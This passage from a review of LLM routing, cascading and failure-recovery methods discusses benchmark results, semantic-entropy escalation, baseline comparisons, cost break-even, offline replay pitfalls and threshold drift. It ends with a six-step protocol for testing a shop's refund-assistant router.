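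The comparison with the routers isn't quite fair, because the pilot used graded tasks from the benchmark and the routers had none. So it doesn't show that choosing for a whole workload is better than choosing for each request when both have the same information. But a pilot is much simpler than a router and needs very little data, so the comparison does suggest that an operator should run a pilot before building a router.

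### Where has choosing by type worked?

The clearest evidence for choosing a repair by failure type comes from faults that are easy to detect. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) introduced faults such as timeouts, outdated documents and malformed outputs into 100 artificial tasks. Their system inferred the type of fault and applied a matching repair, such as retrying after a timeout or searching again if a document was outdated. The table shows success rates when every policy had the same number of recovery attempts.

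| Policy | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Always make a new plan | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Match the repair to the fault | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

In a separate test, removing the component that identified the fault lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%, so retrying alone didn't account for the whole gain. Choosing by failure type had the largest advantage when the system had only one attempt. With five attempts, always retrying did almost as well, so matching the intervention to the failure matters most when attempts are expensive or risky, as when an agent issues refunds.

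However, this test was very favourable to matching because the researchers designed both the faults and the repairs, and simulated the tools. Chance may also have affected the results, since five policies that repaired nothing in a test with silent faults had success rates between 82.4% and 86.8%. Adding a verifier raised success in that test to 100%, but only for the kinds of fault built into it. When a real model chose the tools and wrote the answers, always retrying, always replanning and matched repair each succeeded in all 30 runs.

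Two other benchmarks fit this pattern. In *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), an adaptive policy chose which supporting operations each task needed, such as running code or verifying a result, while a static policy always used two. The adaptive policy had 109 unrecovered tool, code or delegation failures in 5,400 runs, compared with 408 for the static one. But ordinary task failures were almost equal, at 1,060 and 1,050. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), fixed and retry policies recovered from 8% of hidden faults, while a language model acting as router recovered from 83%. However, *OrchestraBench* attributes most of the router's success to a trusted value it had been given from an earlier step.

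A correct diagnosis may not lead to a working repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) tested models on faults in large software systems and found a clear gap between identifying the cause and choosing a valid repair. In 29.7% of the invalid repairs, the model chose a plausible operation but wrote a plan that didn't meet the requirements. Faults with a routine remedy, such as a restart, were easier.

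The results in *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) are harder to reconcile with the failed routers, because the main experiments also used Qwen3.5-9B. Sentry monitors an agent while it works for invalid actions, loops and reasoning that the evidence doesn't support. When it detects a loop or unsupported reasoning, it retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries after the same kind of failure. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the average reward on new tasks was 0.186 for the agent alone and 0.251 with Sentry's general repair instructions. The average rose to 0.364 when Sentry could also retrieve lessons from a fixed collection, and to 0.495 when it kept adding lessons during the test.

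Matching the lessons to the failure seems to have helped. Averaged over WebShop and a second benchmark, performance was about 11% lower when Sentry matched only the broad type of failure, 19% lower when it ignored the type, and 29% lower when it chose lessons at random. In one test, intervening without first checking whether the agent needed help earned a reward of 0.136, compared with 0.170 for never intervening.

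Sentry has two advantages over the routers that failed. It diagnoses the failure from what the agent has just done rather than predicting it from the task's text, and it can redirect the agent without starting again. In 200 cases where Ji and colleagues continued the same run with and without Sentry's advice, the final score was higher with the advice in 74 and lower in 25. But Sentry used 54% more tokens than the agent alone, and its published comparisons don't include switching to a stronger model, which was the best repair for every failure type in the December study.

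That study also didn't test asking the user or passing a case to a person, both of which a deployed system needs, and its routing, recovery and silent-failure analyses all concern Qwen. Its results are therefore compatible with the small advantage that Li and colleagues' PROUR had over systems that could only ask or only check. A stronger model can replace a weaker one on almost any task, which makes a single fixed policy hard to beat. But asking the customer and reading the shop's records can't replace each other, so a shop that always did only one would fail on some requests. Doing both every time would avoid that but trouble many customers with unnecessary questions.

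## How should a claimed improvement be tested?

Several of the gains described so far shrank or vanished when measured against a fixed policy or a random choice at the same cost. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), three researchers at Cisco, found this flaw in one of their own results and published the checks that exposed it. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* examines whether a system can use semantic entropy, the disagreement in meaning among a small model's sampled answers, to decide when to call a larger model. The small model, Gemma-3 1B, answered 250 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark ten times each, and its most common answer to each was scored. It got 37.2% right, compared with 48.4% for Gemma-3 12B.

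### What should the score predict?

A score could predict that the small model is wrong, that the large model is right, or that escalation would repair the answer, meaning that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. Of the 250 problems, both models solved 71, only the small one solved 22, only the large one solved 50, and neither solved 107. The table shows the AUROC for each target, using low entropy to predict that the large model is right. The last column is for a hypothetical detector that identifies all 157 of the small model's errors but does not distinguish between them.

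| Target | Problems that meet it | Semantic entropy | Perfect error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model wrong | 157 | 0.871 | 1.00 |
| Large model right | 121 | 0.639 | 0.71 |
| Escalation repairs the answer | 50 | 0.734 | 0.73 |

Even the perfect detector does poorly on repairs, because the large model also fails on 107 of the errors it flags. It ranks a repairable error above the 93 right answers but only ties it with those 107. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is

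$$\frac{93+107/2}{200}\approx0.73.$$

Semantic entropy therefore predicted repairs about as well as perfect knowledge of the small model's errors would have. This result is less certain than the one for errors, though. On a second sample of 150 problems, the AUROC was 0.863 for errors but only 0.648 for repairs. Entropy was worst at predicting whether the large model would be right, because the small model's answers indicate this only to the extent that the same problems are hard for both models.

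Pishehvar and colleagues then escalated the problems with the highest entropy. The counts in the next table follow from the percentages they published.

| Problems escalated | Rescues | Harms | Accuracy | Accuracy if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 43 | 14 | 1 | 42.4% | 39.1% |
| 92 | 34 | 2 | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| 141 | 45 | 6 | 52.8% | 43.5% |
| 193 | 50 | 14 | 51.6% | 46.0% |
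| 250 | 50 | 22 | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| 50 (oracle) | 50 | 0 | 57.2% | – |

At its best escalation rate, the router was 9.3 percentage points more accurate than escalating the same number of problems at random. It also beat always using the large model by 4.4 points, or 11 problems, because it kept 16 of the 22 answers that only the small model got right and failed to escalate only five problems that only the large model got right. However, the researchers picked that escalation rate using the same problems on which they scored the router. When they drew new samples for these problems, the lead over the large model at almost the same rate was seven problems.

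### Would a simpler rule do as well?

Random escalation is an essential comparison because any cascade saves money by sending fewer requests to the expensive model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a cascade in which a cheap verifier checked claims against retrieved documents and passed the doubtful ones to a frontier model. The frontier model alone scored 73.83 at a cost of $8.93 per thousand claims, while the cascade scored 0.27 points higher for $2.94. Escalating a random 30.9% of claims scored 73.36 for $2.81, which was not clearly different from the frontier model's score. The saving came from escalating only some of the claims, and there was no clear evidence that the cascade's confidence score had picked the right ones.

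A signal can beat random escalation and still be redundant if the question alone is enough to predict failure equally well. Pishehvar and colleagues found this with made-up arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy, which required ten sampled answers and dozens of comparisons between them, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. They first accepted this as a positive result. They then tried multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, both of which a short program can read from the question. This rule scored 0.839 and 0.830 without any sampled answers.

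The two runs used the same 96 questions, so the difference of 0.037 for entropy came from resampling alone. The researchers therefore treat differences below about 0.04 as noise. Smaller tests are even less reliable. In a pilot with 15 questions, the model's token probabilities predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.857, but with 96 questions the AUROC was 0.43, worse than chance.

On GSM8K, semantic entropy passed the same check. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.649 for question difficulty. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which a deployed system wouldn't have. But line count is a crude measure, and a classifier trained on many graded questions might do better.

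A difficulty baseline needs more care when the target is repair. Escalation helps most on problems of medium difficulty, because both models solve the easiest problems and neither solves the hardest. A rule that always escalates the hardest problems therefore does badly even if difficulty is informative. The researchers also tried scoring each question by how often escalation helped on other questions of similar difficulty. This didn't help on GSM8K (0.499, compared with 0.522 for difficulty itself), so they recommend computing both baselines and requiring the signal to beat the better one.

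Routing by task type also needs no forecast. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 14 models twice on 294 questions covering seven task types in three languages. A question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly both times. The best single model got 245 questions correct at $7.69 per run. A fixed table that assigned one model to each combination of task type and language got 262 correct at $3.33 per run, and even an oracle would have reached only 274.

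Some of the table's lead is probably luck, because Lee chose the models and scored the table on the same questions, with only 14 questions per combination. Even so, a learned router could have gained at most 12 more questions. Repeating the run changed 5.37% of the individual scores, although Lee had set the models to answer as consistently as possible. A small win for a router could easily be such variation.

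*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, reports that several recent routing methods, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably outperform a simple baseline.

### How much room is there for improvement?

Before building a router, an operator can check whether one could improve accuracy. As with retrieval, an oracle's lead over always intervening equals the harm rate, which here is the share of questions that only the small model gets right. Pishehvar and colleagues call this lead oracle headroom. It was 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K but 2.1 on the arithmetic problems (two questions out of 96), so no signal could have produced a convincing accuracy gain on the arithmetic problems.

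A perfect router would still have cut the calls to the large model from 96 to 28, so an operator who mainly wants to save money should also check how many calls such a router would avoid.

Headroom also can't show whether escalation is the right intervention. In a small preliminary test on PopQA, a third benchmark, which asks about obscure facts, the large model failed on 72% of the questions, and the small model got none of those right. The answers were missing from both models, so the system needed retrieval. The researchers nearly misread this test because their program kept only the last sentence of each reply before grading it, which often removed the answer. Grading the full replies raised the large model's accuracy from 12% to 28% and the small one's from 4% to 12%.

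Measured headroom can also include lucky runs, as it did in the December study. Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. A router that picks one model has a 10% chance of success, whichever model it picks. If the models' successes are independent, at least one model will succeed with probability $1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%$, and an oracle that sees all the answers gets credit for that success. Chen (2026) uses this example in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* to separate what a router could achieve by choosing one model from what an oracle achieves by seeing every result.

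Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured the effect with five copies of a model whose training differed only in the random seed. They drew 16 answers per copy for each geometry problem and counted a problem as covered if at least 10% of a copy's answers were right. Choosing the best copy for each problem appeared to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than using the best single copy for all of them. But shuffling the answers among the copies still produced an average gap of 9.6 points. The gap fell to 2.0 points when they chose copies using half the answers and scored them on the other half. None of their routers gained a detectable advantage, as expected if most of the apparent specialisation was noise.

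### Does the forecast cost more than it saves?

The break-even condition for a two-model cascade also applies to semantic entropy, except that the first model's cost now covers every sample. If a small-model answer costs 1 unit and a large-model answer $\gamma$ units, a router that draws $k$ samples per request and escalates a share $r$ is cheaper than always calling the large model only if

$$k+r\gamma<\gamma,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma>\frac{k}{1-r}.$$

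A router that draws ten samples from the small model and escalates 30% of requests saves money only if the large model costs more than $10/0.7\approx14.3$ times as much per answer as the small one. At the most accurate setting on GSM8K, where 56% of problems were escalated, the ratio has to exceed about 23. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated cost roughly from model size, which puts the ratio for the large Gemma model at about 12. At that ratio, their router would cost 16.7 times as much per problem as a single small-model answer, compared with 12 times for always using the large model.

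Escalating fewer problems can't fix this. At a ratio of 12, the router saves money only if it escalates fewer than one problem in six, and at about that rate its accuracy was 42.4%, below the large model's 48.4%. Drawing fewer samples works better. The AUROC for errors was about the same with five samples (0.865) as with ten (0.862) in the same test. Combining five-sample entropy with token probabilities and escalating 40% of problems cost 9.8 units and gave 50.8% accuracy. That is 18% cheaper than always using the large model, with six more problems solved, although the result again comes from the best settings on one set of problems.

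The researchers also tried to avoid live sampling by reusing past outcomes. They ran both models on a set of questions and stored the results. For each new question, the system found the most similar stored questions and used their results to predict the outcome. On arithmetic, this method had an AUROC of 0.908 for predicting whether the large model would be right.

Before trying the shortcut on GSM8K, they checked what its similarity measure had captured. An arithmetic question's stored neighbours predicted its difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so the shortcut was mostly looking up how hard the question was. The wording of a GSM8K problem reveals much less about its difficulty, and they correctly predicted that the shortcut would fail there. The correlation was 0.23, and the AUROC fell to 0.518, about chance. They hadn't kept the individual scores needed for a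 confidence interval, but a fall this large is unlikely to be noise.

The shortcut still cost only 6.8 units per question at the same escalation rate, and it predicted the small model's errors slightly better than chance (0.607). But at its default threshold, its judgment of whether escalation would help was right on only 73% of problems, while never escalating would have been right on 80%.

### What does an offline replay miss?

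All these GSM8K comparisons are offline replays, in which researchers record the models' answers and calculate what each policy would have returned. Replay works well for single questions if the record includes the outcomes of every option, but a deployed system's log does not include them all. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that the old router's choices also bias the comparison. If the shop has always sent the hardest refund questions to a stronger model, that model may have the higher error rate in the log even though it is better.

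The shop can correct for this if its router sometimes chooses at random. If a kind of request had a 10% chance of going to the stronger model, the shop can count each such outcome ten times. If the chance was zero, reweighting can't supply the missing outcomes. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) proposes testing audits that run all the options on between 1% and 30% of requests. These audits also show whether the requests or the models' performance have changed.

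Labels can also arrive late. If a customer complains about a mistaken refusal after three weeks, a replay of last week's log will count the refusal as a success. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a system with delayed feedback in which the known weaknesses of reweighting together reversed a decision about which policy was better. Even immediate feedback from experts can be misleading. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reports that when staff rejected a system's suggestions, 37.2% of the rejections reflected personal preference or optional steps.

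An error count can also favour a policy that loses money. If a router prevents ten wrong delivery dates that would cost the shop $1 each but causes two mistaken refunds of $80 each, there are eight fewer errors, but the shop is $150 worse off.

The most serious problem arises when an intervention changes what happens next. If the assistant had asked which headphones the customer meant, the customer would have written a reply that the old log doesn't contain. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this with agents that repair software. After an agent had done part of a task, either the same model or a different one continued from that point. When a different model took over early, only 3–8% of the later recorded steps still matched the situation the agent was in. Even when the same model continued, only 27–74% matched.

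Gonuguntla also tested a replay that assumed a model taking over would succeed whenever its own separate run had succeeded. The replay agreed with the real outcome in at least 97% of cases, but only because nearly every attempt failed. It missed all three real successes and predicted two that didn't happen. Because there were only these five cases and both models were weak, the size of the problem for better agents is unknown. But the mismatch in later steps is well established in this test, and an operator shouldn't trust a replay to evaluate interventions in the middle of a task.

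### How do thresholds go stale?

Few studies test routers on changed data, which the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) calls "a real gap". In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) studied the effect of changing the model. Their system kept every answer option whose probability passed a threshold, set so that the right answer would be kept about 90% of the time. After they trained Llama-3 8B on a series of further tasks, the share of questions for which the right answer was kept fell from 92% to 61%, while the model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its starting value.

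Training had shifted the probabilities without changing most of the model's first choices, so an operator who checked only accuracy after the update would have missed the problem. In the hardest test, the old threshold lost 33.1 points on this measure. Setting a new threshold for each task with 200 graded examples reduced the loss to 1.8 points, while setting one new threshold for all tasks reduced it to 5.6. These thresholds determined which answer options to keep, not when to abstain, but an abstention threshold on the same probabilities could become outdated in the same way.

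*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) set abstention thresholds with a statistical test meant to keep the error rate among answered requests at or below 10%. It then changed the requests in nine ways, including new subjects, a different mix of categories and reworded options, and repeated each test with three versions of the model.

| Confidence score | Limit exceeded, 0.6-billion-parameter model | Limit exceeded, 4-billion-parameter model |
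|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 15 of 27 tests | 5 of 27 tests |
| Learned from several uncertainty signals | 5 of 27 tests | 3 of 27 tests |

The better score helped considerably but didn't restore the guarantee. At a stricter limit of 5%, some methods stayed within it because they answered nothing. On two sets of unfamiliar requests, even the 5% of decisions in which the smaller model was most confident were wrong 30–60% of the time, so no threshold on its confidence could have helped much there.

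Monitoring can warn an operator that a threshold needs checking. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each category in the latest 50 requests with how often it had done so before. The comparison detected 95–99% of changes in the mix of categories, which monitors of confidence and wording had missed. For system updates, *RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions on a permanent set of requests and measuring how often the type of outcome changes, such as from abstaining to answering. If 30 of 1,000 requests change, someone can read those 30. This measure misses answers that change from right to wrong, so the operator also has to grade the answers.

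### Has anyone run a live trial?

Borovkov and colleagues ran randomised trials of a customer support system at T-Tech, with about 15,000 customers in each group. One model proposes each step, such as filling in a form or sending a message. A second model, trained on which proposals staff had accepted, estimates whether the step is right. The system carries out important steps only if this estimate passes a threshold, and otherwise hands over to an employee.

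The system reduced staff's active time per customer from 227 seconds when they worked alone to 139 seconds, and it completed 45% of sessions without them. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference in how correctly the cases were resolved. In another trial, removing a requirement that an employee confirm the final step reduced staff time by 20%, from 188 to 150 seconds (the paper incorrectly reports 25%), again without a significant loss of correctness.

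This is strong evidence that selective automation can save staff time in a real business. It is weaker evidence for the failure forecasts, because the trials compared the system with staff, a scripted chatbot and mandatory confirmation. A group in which the system handed over the same number of steps at random would have shown how much the second model contributed. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't establish that quality was equal.

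The customer service pilot by Guo and colleagues was live but not randomised. It saved 58%, close to the 62% they had predicted from simulation, and weekly recalibration kept the rate of unacceptable answers accepted by the cascade at 4.8%, just under the 5% limit. In a separate expert review of 500 responses, 2.6% were unacceptable, compared with 1.8% for the previous system. At 5,000 requests a day, that would mean about 40 more bad responses, though the sample is too small to be sure of the difference. The company considered the saving worth it. The pilot also revealed two kinds of failure absent from the benchmark: garbled text from scanned documents and references to earlier messages in a conversation.

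### A short test protocol

The shop could test a router for its refund assistant in six steps.

1. Before looking at any results, it decides what each type of error and each intervention costs, including the customer's wait.
2. It grades 2,000 requests from March and runs every available intervention on them twice. It uses these results to choose the best fixed policy, set the router's thresholds and build a simple rule based on the kind of request. If an oracle that chooses from the first run barely improves accuracy or cost in the second, the shop can stop here.
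3. It freezes the models, prompts and thresholds and tests them on 2,000 requests from May. The router has to beat the best fixed policy, the simple rule and a random choice of interventions with the same total cost, which includes the cost of the forecasts.
4. It counts rescues and harms separately for refunds and deliveries and weights them by severity. If only the router is right on 60 requests and only the fixed policy is right on 40, the router leads by 20 requests with a standard error of about 10, so the lead is only just distinguishable from chance.
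5. It assigns new customers at random to the router or the best fixed policy, because an offline test can't show how they would respond to a question. It waits for late complaints before comparing the groups, and also grades a random sample of cases without complaints.
6. After launch, it keeps sending a small random share of low-risk requests to the other interventions. It grades a new sample and resets the thresholds whenever the model, the prompt or the return policy changes.
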